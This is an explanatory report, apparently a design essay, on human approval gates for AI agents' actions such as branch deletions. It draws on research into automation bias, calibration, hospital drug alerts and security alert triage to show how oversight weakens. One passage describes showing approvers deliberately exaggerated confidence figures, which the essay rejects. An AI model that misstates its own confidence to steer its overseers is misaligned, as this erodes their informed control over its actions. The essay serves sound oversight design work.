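The request below combines these elements. "Tested" means an experiment examined the element in some other task, since none of these studies involved approving an agent's actions. "Analogy" means the support comes from arithmetic or from research on a different question. Every extra line takes some of the approver's attention, so the probability and the possible loss should be the most prominent.

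| What the approver sees | Support |
|---|---|
| Delete 3 branches from the shared server: `git push origin --delete login-fix export-v2 pricing-test` | Current practice |
| **4% chance of deleting work that exists nowhere else** | Tested: helped pilots (McGuirl and Sarter) and changed students' answers (Spain and Bliss), but had no clear effect on choices of drug plan (Price) |
| About 40 in 1,000 similar deletions | Analogy: natural frequencies help with a calculation that the scorer has already done |
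| Amber mark: above the 1% limit | Tested: graded alarms helped in some experiments and not in others |
| **Possible loss: about two days' work, with no backup on the server** | Analogy: the break-even calculation |
| Reason: `export-v2` has changes that are not in the main version, and its author may or may not have a copy | Tested in part: wrong descriptions did less damage than wrong instructions |
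| Based on 1,200 past deletions; the true rate is probably 3% to 5% | Analogy: statistical reasoning about when to investigate |
| Buttons: Show the changes in `export-v2`, Yes, No | Tested: an inspection button greatly reduced wrong decisions in the chemical plant experiment, but took time from the other task |

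## How approvers combine the estimate with their own judgement

An approver who sees a 4% risk estimate beside a deletion usually has an opinion about the deletion already, from reading the command or knowing the project. They may accept a low estimate without checking, which is automation bias, or stick to their first impression and give a good estimate too little weight. Anything that makes approvers more sceptical of wrong estimates may also make them ignore right ones.

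### Accepting an estimate without checking

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on pilots, plant operators and others who work with automated aids. They traced automation bias to attention. People often have several things to do, and checking a system that is nearly always right rarely turns up anything, so they shift their attention elsewhere. Some stop looking at the underlying information, while others look at it without taking in what contradicts the system. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither simple practice nor instructions solve the problem.

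Joachim Meyer, who studies warnings, distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when there is no alarm. An approver complies when they stop an action rated "40%" and relies when they approve one rated "0.4%". False alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance, although a 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both. Too much compliance is soon noticed because the agent stops and the user complains, but the harmful actions that get through because of too much reliance may go unnoticed for weeks.

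*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes how far reliance on wrong advice can go. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time. The suggestions were categories without probabilities, so showing a probability such as 55% might have misled the radiologists less. People also follow bad advice from other people. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI, and wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as AI or human.

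### Giving a good estimate too little weight

The best evidence for the opposite error comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and stated the probability that each patient had certain conditions. For some patients, they also saw an algorithm's probabilities, the clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the averaged judgement of five chest specialists.

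The algorithm dates from 2019, so its accuracy is now mainly of historical interest. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their answers towards the algorithm's, which helped when its probabilities were close to 0% or 100% and hurt when they were in between. They took about as long with the probabilities as without them.

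Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who combines the AI's evidence with their own perfectly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. Automation bias means that *b* is larger than *d*, and automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*. The radiologists showed automation neglect, and they also treated the algorithm's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

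The second mistake, treating two estimates as independent when they rest on the same evidence, is easy to make at an approval gate. Suppose 1% of deletions are harmful. An approver notices that `export-v2` has changes that are not in the main version, and puts the risk at 10%. The scorer also gives 10%, for the same reason. The risk is still 10%, because the scorer has added no new evidence. But each estimate is an elevenfold increase in the odds over the 1% base rate, so an approver who counts both increases will arrive at 55%. The mistake is more dangerous when it makes the risk look too low. Two estimates of 0.1% based on the same reassuring fact can seem to justify 0.01%.

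In the model, people who only underweight the AI still benefit from seeing its estimate. But double counting can make decisions worse than if people had not seen the estimate at all. This is a good reason to tell approvers which facts the estimate already reflects.

Given both mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the algorithm alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the algorithm's probabilities. The equivalent at an approval gate would be to filter requests with the estimate without showing it to approvers. That conclusion may be too pessimistic for approvers who use the same scorer every day, since the radiologists had only fifty example cases to get to know the algorithm. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found neglect in a separate experiment. Its estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight when they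 believe it is more accurate, so showing approvers the scorer's record might help.

### When the displayed score is wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a real case in which experienced staff saw some wrong scores. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. They needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated. A software fault made some scores wrong, partly because the system read some items in a family's history as zero. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

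The workers used the tool, investigating 71% of the cases that belonged in the highest-risk group, up from 58% before they had it. But they also relied on their own judgement. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of those with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers' suspicions seem to have been justified. They were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

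Most of the errors were small, and the workers could check the score against the call they had heard, the correct records, and their experience of learning the job without a score. An approver who knows nothing about `export-v2` except the scorer's estimate can't tell that the estimate is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether workers who start with the tool will develop the same skill. That question also applies to programmers who have always worked with agents.

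### Learning to correct a misleading figure

People might also learn from experience that a scorer's figures run too high or too low. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Both colours had the same number of dots, so only the confidence figure could help. The AI was right half the time in each of the study's four conditions.

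| Condition | The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mostly above 50% when right, below when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Shifted upwards | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Shifted downwards | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Mostly below 50% when right, above when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for a steady bias within 50 trials. The reversed figures were much harder to correct for. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the group shown them were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

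Participants mostly learned where to put a cut-off. Even the standard AI wasn't calibrated. Under the distributions Li and Steyvers used, it was right about 96% of the time when its stated confidence was 60%. So the experiment doesn't show that people can learn what a 4% risk means.

Participants also got far better feedback than approvers do. They saw the AI make about 25 mistakes in 50 trials and learned of each one immediately. If 2% of requests are harmful, 50 requests contain one harmful action on average. The approver may learn that it was harmful only much later, or never if they vetoed it, so developers can't rely on approvers to correct a badly calibrated scorer.

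### Why a calibrated estimate can still mislead

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate may not lead a rational person to the best decisions. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational person treats a higher estimate as a reason for more caution, all else being equal. It proves that in some situations, anyone who does this will make worse decisions than they could.

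For example, suppose an approver skims ordinary-looking commands but investigates alarming ones closely. The scorer gives the ordinary ones 2% and the alarming ones 5%:

| | Harmful when the approver is unworried | Harmful when the approver is worried | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary-looking commands | 18 of 900 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 2% |
| 1,000 alarming-looking commands | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 46 of 200 (23%) | 5% |

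The estimates are calibrated, since 20 and 50 of the commands are harmful. The approver's judgement is also informative, because 16% of the commands that worry them are harmful, compared with 1.3% of the rest.

If a needless veto wastes 10 minutes and a harmful approval wastes 960, the break-even point is a risk of about 1%. The approver should then approve the 800 alarming commands that don't worry them, because they have investigated those properly, and veto everything else. This policy loses 253 hours in total, but it requires an unworried approver to approve commands with a 5% estimate and veto those with a 2% estimate, which hardly anyone would do. The best policy that never treats a higher estimate as safer is to veto everything, which loses 322 hours.

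Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an estimate aligned if harm never becomes less common as the estimate and the person's own concern rise. To align it, they calibrate the scorer separately for each level of concern. In the example, the approver would then see 2% for ordinary commands, 0.5% for alarming commands that don't worry the approver and 23% for alarming commands that do. With these estimates, a simple 1% rule would give the best result.

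This works only if the approver states their concern before seeing the estimate and every group has enough harmful cases to calibrate on. One group in the example has only four. The displayed figure would already include the approver's opinion, so if they adjusted it for their own doubts, they would count that opinion twice.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea on 703 people, 302 of whom only supplied calibration data. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability that the card was red and could change their guess. To reduce alignment in one group, the researchers skewed the visible cards so that players tended to see too many red cards when the true chance of red was below the AI's figure, and too few when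 it was above.

When players' first guess was the less likely colour, the two better-aligned groups ended on the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than the poorly aligned group. Recalibrating the AI for people who saw the skewed cards improved their final guesses by only about 2 points. The large difference therefore came from changing what people saw, but a scorer's developer could copy only the recalibration.

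The theory also doesn't fully explain the large difference, because the best accuracy that a sensible player could have reached was almost the same in every group. Alignment may instead make a good strategy easier to learn, as Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) argue in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. With perfect alignment, a person needs to learn only one cut-off in the estimate for each level of their own confidence. If there are four levels and 100 possible estimates, they learn 4 cut-offs instead of the right answer for each of 400 combinations. The paper's mathematical result assumes that people learn the outcome after every decision, but approvers don't.

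### Exaggerating on purpose

If people give an AI's advice too little weight, a designer could compensate by overstating the AI's confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) trained a model on thousands of past decisions to predict how people respond to advice, then used its predictions to choose what confidence to display. In four tasks with images, text and tables, they found that making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's final answers, judged by both accuracy and people's confidence in them, even when the AI's original confidence figures were well calibrated.

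The model from the radiology study shows why this could work. Suppose the base rate is 1% and the scorer has evidence that the approver lacks, which justifies an estimate of 10%. An approver who gives that evidence half its proper weight would estimate the risk at about 3%. The screen would have to show 55% for them to reach 10%.

But another approver may take the figure literally and believe that the deletion is more likely than not to destroy something. Neither approver can compare 55% with a break-even point, and both may later have to justify a decision based on a false number. The benefit may not last either, since the overconfident group in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned to discount the figures within 50 trials. An approval gate exists so that a person can make an informed decision, and exaggerating the risk defeats that purpose. Separate calibration for worried and unworried approvers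 avoids this problem, because each figure still matches how often harm occurs.

### Explanations

Explanations can help people make better decisions or just make people more confident. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They first had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and was about the same, at 48.8%, when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

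In a second experiment with visual puzzles, neither explanations nor probabilities significantly improved on the AI's answer alone. On logic questions from a law school admission test, however, explanations written by a language model helped a lot:

| What people saw (20 per group) | Correct answers | AI errors that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
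| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

The AI was right on 60% of the questions, so only the last group did better than the AI alone. The results probably differed between tasks because people can check a verbal argument against the text of a question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. At a gate, an approver who can open the list of changes can easily verify "`export-v2` has 14 changes that are not in the main version", but cannot easily verify "This command appears potentially destructive". Even with the best explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's errors.

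Whether an explanation should argue for or against the AI's advice can also depend on how much the person trusts that advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with science questions and medical diagnoses. Showing people arguments for the advice when they reported low trust, and arguments against it when they reported high trust, reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. A gate could similarly show a reason to doubt a low estimate, such as "the scorer cannot see unsaved work on other machines". Deciding when to show it is difficult, because the researchers couldn't reliably infer trust from people's behaviour and had to ask after every decision.

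Results in the wider literature are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. Common interventions, such as explanations, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six.

### Asking for a judgement first

Another way to make approvers think is to hide the estimate until they have given their own opinion. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this kind of design and others that force people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's advice. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

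Making a judgement before seeing the AI's doesn't remove over-reliance. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors always made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they switched to its answer 26% of the time if their trust in it was high, compared with 8% otherwise. Forced pauses reduced this kind of error but didn't help people who trusted the AI too little.

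Committing to an answer may also make people defend it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of expert trivia players answered questions before seeing suggestions from two AI systems. The teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of cases and abandoned their own correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. When one of the systems repeated the team's wrong answer, the rate of missed correct suggestions rose to 64.5%. An approver who has already said "looks fine" may likewise treat a 0.4% estimate as confirmation and a 4% estimate as a scoring error. Explanations that cited specific clues made the teams 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer, so asking approvers to commit first may work better when the estimate comes with specific reasons.

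The judgement an approver makes before seeing the estimate is also not fully independent once they have used the scorer for a while. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict incomes, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. People's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's stated confidence and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. Immediate feedback weakened the effect, but approvers seldom get it. An approver who has seen "0.3%" all morning may therefore feel unworried before the next estimate appears.

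In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used a multi-step sequence in which people typically answered before seeing the AI's advice, so it is hard to isolate the effect of asking for their answer first from existing research. A gate that shows the estimate immediately could produce more automation bias than those experiments suggest.

Asking first also takes time on every request. If the question adds 20 seconds to a one-minute review, the review takes a third longer. For an action that was barely worth reviewing, the approver's catch rate would also have to rise by a third to justify the extra time, from 13.6% to about 18% for approvers like those in Anthropic's experiment. For an action with ten times the expected loss, a rise to about 14% would be enough. The same arithmetic applies to an explanation that takes 20 seconds to read. Both remedies make more sense for deleting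 a customer database than for editing a scratch file.

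## What hospital alerts show about volume, severity levels and forced stops

Laboratory experiments are too short to show how people treat warnings after receiving thousands of them. Hospitals have years of records on this, because their software has long interrupted doctors with warnings as they prescribe.

Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The ordering software checks the antibiotic against the patient's other drugs, allergies and recorded conditions, and shows an alert if the combination is on a list of dangerous ones. The doctor can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or override it and go ahead. Overriding an alert corresponds to approving an AI agent's flagged action, and accepting the alert corresponds to vetoing the action.

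### Override rates

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors compared overrides with the patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Often the prescriber planned to monitor the patient, or knew that the patient had taken the drug combination before without trouble. So a 90% override rate alone can't show whether the doctors are careless or the alerts are bad. Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten of the prompts they get, and that rate is ambiguous in the same way.

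A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't prove that people are paying attention, either. In one of the reviewed studies, intensive-care staff overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, then, staff wrongly overrode about 10 and accepted only 7. Even if all 7 accepted alerts needed action, staff overrode about 60% of the alerts that needed it. Someone who overrode all 100 without reading them would have been right 83% of the time.

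In another intensive-care study in the review, inappropriate overrides were also more dangerous, with 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate overrides. An evaluation of an approval gate should therefore measure the share of harmful actions that people approve, because their overall approval rate is a poor measure of it.

Many alerts deserve to be overridden. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant, or the doctor was already dealing with the problem. Even alerts with the highest severity rating can be mostly false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions.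 When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in 3.2% of cases. About half of the alerts concerned one combination of two blood thinners. The rating described how bad an interaction could be, but the software didn't use facts about the patient that affect how likely that interaction was.

### Overload, repetition and habit

People use "alert fatigue" for at least two problems. One is overload, in which a person gets too much information at once to pick out what matters. Another is desensitisation, in which a person responds less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it. Overload calls for fewer useless alerts, while desensitisation might call for changing how an alert looks.

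Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for both in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). The records included about 1.3 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

Clinicians who got one more reminder per visit on average were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in that share. Acceptance did not clearly vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had. These results suggest that the number of alerts per task, and how many of them are repeats, may matter more than the total amount of work, whereas Turan's simulated approver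 gets worse with every request.

The evidence against desensitisation is weaker. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated later in the season. They also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

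Their study compared clinicians without changing what anyone saw, so it can't show that removing repeated alerts would make them more attentive. Ignoring a repeat may also be sensible. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time, perhaps because nothing about the patient had changed.

A few badly designed alerts can cause much of the overload. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of about 1,500 interrupting alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides in six months. The study excluded drug interaction and allergy alerts. The worst alert reminded doctors to check which medicines a patient took at home. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, and staff overrode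 it 99% of the time. Others existed because regulations required them. A team running an approval gate could similarly count which rules produce the most prompts and review those first, but before deleting a rule it would have to check whether the approved actions were harmless.

### Severity levels

Hospitals have also tried sorting alerts by severity so that the serious ones stand out. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared past alerts at two academic hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One hospital showed every alert the same way. At the other, the software blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted the doctor for the middle level and displayed the lowest level without interrupting.

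Doctors at the hospital with severity levels accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The 100% only shows that the block worked, since doctors couldn't override it. The middle-level figures are more informative because doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts. They accepted 29% at the hospital with levels and 10% at the other. The difference may be because doctors at the hospital with levels got fewer interruptions, because the levels helped them see what mattered, or because the hospitals differed in some other way.

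Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later gave up a system of this kind. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) studied this reverse change in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*. The hospital's new commercial software still had three levels, but it interrupted the doctor for all of them and distinguished them only by colour, icon and label. Interrupting alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Nine months after the switch, the hospital halved that rate by hiding the lowest level.

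| Period | Most severe alerts accepted | Middle-level alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Old software, last six months | 100% (forced stop) | 29.3% |
| New software, first six months | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| New software, six months before hiding the lowest level | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| New software, six months after hiding it | 12.7% | 9.2% |

Acceptance fell even for the same pairs of drugs, so the new software's longer list of interactions doesn't fully explain the fall. Halving the number of alerts raised acceptance by only a few percentage points, so volume doesn't explain most of it either. Wright and colleagues suspect that losing the strong differences between severity levels mattered most, but other things changed at the same time. The old software showed an alert as soon as the doctor picked a drug and required a separate response to each one. The new software showed all the alerts together when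 the doctor signed the orders, and one click could override them all.

With the new software, doctors accepted the most severe alerts almost as rarely as the middle ones, so colours and labels seem to have had little effect by themselves. An amber or red mark at an approval gate may also have little effect if every request has the same Yes button. Requiring an inspection before anyone can approve a high-risk action would set it apart more clearly.

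Removing less severe alerts can also look more successful than it is. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a hospital in Baltimore that began showing only severe interaction alerts. Among orders that triggered a single alert of any kind, the number of interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461 over five months. The share that prescribers accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number they accepted fell from 398 to 175. If many of the alerts they would have accepted had prevented harm, the change may have made patients less safe.

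The rise to 3.9% doesn't show that prescribers became more attentive. The researchers couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier data, so prescribers may have accepted severe ones just as often before. Acceptance of alerts about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Both rates should have risen if fewer interruptions had made prescribers read the remaining alerts more carefully.

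### Forced stops

If people override warnings, a hospital can make overriding harder. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues began a randomised trial of this at two hospitals in Philadelphia (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*). The trial targeted prescriptions that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together can cause serious bleeding.

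The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. For one group, the software blocked the order until the clinician called the pharmacy or stated that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The control group got the usual phone call from a pharmacist. The researchers counted how often clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert or, in the control group, of when the alert would have appeared.

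Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 111 of 194 forced-stop alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

But four patients in the forced-stop group did not get needed treatment on time. One got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient was not given it preventively. Two others got warfarin one and three days late. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. It had at first questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

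Strom and Schinnar write that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed how many patients bled after getting both drugs. The 194 alerts also involved only 52 patients, so about 8% of patients had a delay. The hospitals disagreed about how dangerous the combination was. Brigham and Women's put it in its middle severity level, which let doctors go ahead if they gave a reason.

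Making people stop doesn't necessarily change their minds. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors who wanted to prescribe a prohibited drug combination had to get a password from a pharmacist that changed daily. They still overrode 65.3% of the 170 distinct alerts counted in a year (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015, *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*), and with the password step they could hardly have done so by reflex. Medical records showed no resulting harm, but with only 111 overrides, the true rate of harm could still be almost 3%. The system also asked for a reason, but nearly everyone chose "others", so requiring an explanation doesn't guarantee a useful one.

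At an approval gate, a forced stop reduces harmful approvals but causes more needless vetoes and delays. The delays can cause harm too. If an agent is trying to undo a faulty update while a company's website is down, every minute of waiting prolongs the outage. A forced stop therefore suits actions that can safely wait and are either very harmful or very likely to cause harm. Someone also needs to be able to override the stop quickly.

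### Screening a score before anyone is interrupted

Prescribing alerts mostly come from fixed rules, but hospitals also use predictive scores, which are closer to a risk estimate for an agent's action. In 2020 Gabriel Escobar and colleagues published an evaluation of a programme that used such a score at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. Every hour, software used electronic records to estimate the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward would soon need intensive care or die.

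These alerts went to nurses in a remote centre rather than directly to ward staff. When a score crossed the threshold, a nurse read the patient's record and decided whether to contact the hospital's rapid-response team, which handles patients who are getting worse. The hospitals started the programme at different times between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could compare patients who triggered alerts with similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started. The comparison covered 43,949 hospital stays, 15,487 of them with the programme. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of dying within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower with the programme.

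Hospitals weren't randomly assigned, and other improvements in care may have contributed. The programme also combined a score, a trained reader and a team ready to act, so the result doesn't show what the score would have done alone. Sending more alerts straight to the ward often causes problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4.

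A company with many agents could similarly have a trained person or a reviewer model check flagged actions before anyone interrupts the user. This works better for some harms than others. A remote reviewer can check whether `export-v2` has a backup, but can't know whether the user meant to include branches on the server. The remote nurses also had time to read a patient's record before the danger became acute, whereas an agent waiting for approval can't proceed until someone answers.

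Machine learning can also reduce the number of alerts. Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses MedAware, which learns from past records and flags prescriptions that look unusual for the patient. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (Bonesteel, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. The alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescriptions. One co-author works at Sheba.

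The figure for changes appears to be a rate per alert. In the original study (Segal et al., 2019), MedAware flagged 0.4% of orders, and 43% of its alerts led to a change. That is about 40 alerts and 17 changes per 10,000 orders. If the older rules produced 100 times as many alerts and each was one-eighth as likely to lead to a change, they would have led to more than 200 changes. Some of those changes were probably unnecessary. But a filter can make each alert far more useful and still miss most of the problems the old alerts caught, so a hospital has to check the orders the filter passes as well as those it flags.

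### Differences between prescriptions and agents' actions

Doctors usually know more about what they are approving than people who approve an AI agent's actions. A prescriber has often examined the patient and chosen the drug, so they may override an alert for good reasons that the software can't take into account. An approver reads a command that an agent wrote, perhaps in a programming language they barely know. The appropriate overrides in hospitals therefore give little reason to trust approvals from people who know less.

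Expertise doesn't have a simple effect on overrides, either. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, found that resident doctors in a Seoul emergency department overrode 64% of alerts. Senior doctors overrode 56%, though they might be expected to override more because they already know what the alerts tell them. In Ancker and colleagues' data, nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, but each group accepted fewer than 1% of them.

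Requests from agents can also arrive much faster than hospital alerts. The typical clinician in that study got about 5,200 reminders and drug alerts a year, or roughly 20 per working day. A coding agent can produce that day's worth of prompts in a single task. If the number of alerts per task drives overload, approvers could be overloaded within an hour.

The base rate of harm is probably also lower for agents. Doctors override most alerts even when one in eleven justifies action. The selective filter from the earlier example would do better than that. With the sensitive filter, though, only about one flagged action in ninety would be harmful, so approvers would have even less reason than doctors to read each request closely.

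Repeated approval requests are also harder to remove safely than repeated hospital alerts. A second alert about the same two drugs in the same patient usually adds little. But when an agent repeats a command such as `make clean`, the files it affects may have changed since the last approval, so a gate can safely skip the second prompt only if it checks that the effects are the same.

Finally, many hospital overrides are appropriate because the doctor can monitor the patient afterward. A doctor who prescribes warfarin with a risky antibiotic can order blood tests and change the dose if the results are bad. Monitoring doesn't help after an agent has deleted the only copy of something. An approval gate can offer a similar choice only by making the action reversible first, for example with a button that backs up the three branches before deleting them.

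## What security work shows about false alarms and habituation

About one hospital drug alert in eleven justified action in the study of older patients. The share is often much lower for the alerts that security analysts review. Like approvers, and unlike most prescribers, analysts also judge activity that someone else started, on systems they may only partly know.

### How analysts triage alerts

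A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its detection tools raise an alert when activity matches known signs of an attack. A central system combines these alerts with other records, and an analyst triages the resulting alarms, deciding whether each one is real, for example by checking what was running on a server at the time. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) puts the volume at tens of thousands of alerts per day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins.

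For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of alerts were false positives and that the team still had to look at all of them. Estimates varied a lot. One survey respondent found one real threat in 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200.

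The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two things. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. For example, one customer sells a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale sets off an alarm. In what one interviewee called a benign trigger, the tool is right about the event, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For instance, a tool may report an outdated version of Java that a company has knowingly kept on its machines. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers, but they base this on what analysts said in interviews, not on a count.

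The same distinction applies at an approval gate. If a scorer flags a harmless command because it contains the word "delete", better software can fix the mistake. But a warning that a command will delete unique work can be accurate even if the user wants that work gone, and only information about the user's wishes can show whether they do. If developers record both as false positives and retrain the scorer to stop flagging them, it may also stop flagging the same deletion when nobody asked for it. It would be better to record why an approver said Yes, and to show "this will delete work that exists nowhere else" separately from any guess about whether the user wants that.

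Analysts often lack the information they need to tell whether an alert is a real threat. In one centre, they investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks depend on what the customer chooses to share. Some also report almost anything suspicious, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring a fine. A company that screens agents' actions for users could easily develop the same habit.

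The retailer Target made the opposite error in 2013. Its new detection tool spotted the attackers' malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a second team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centres avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms enough to risk disrupting the business.

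### What analysts use AI for

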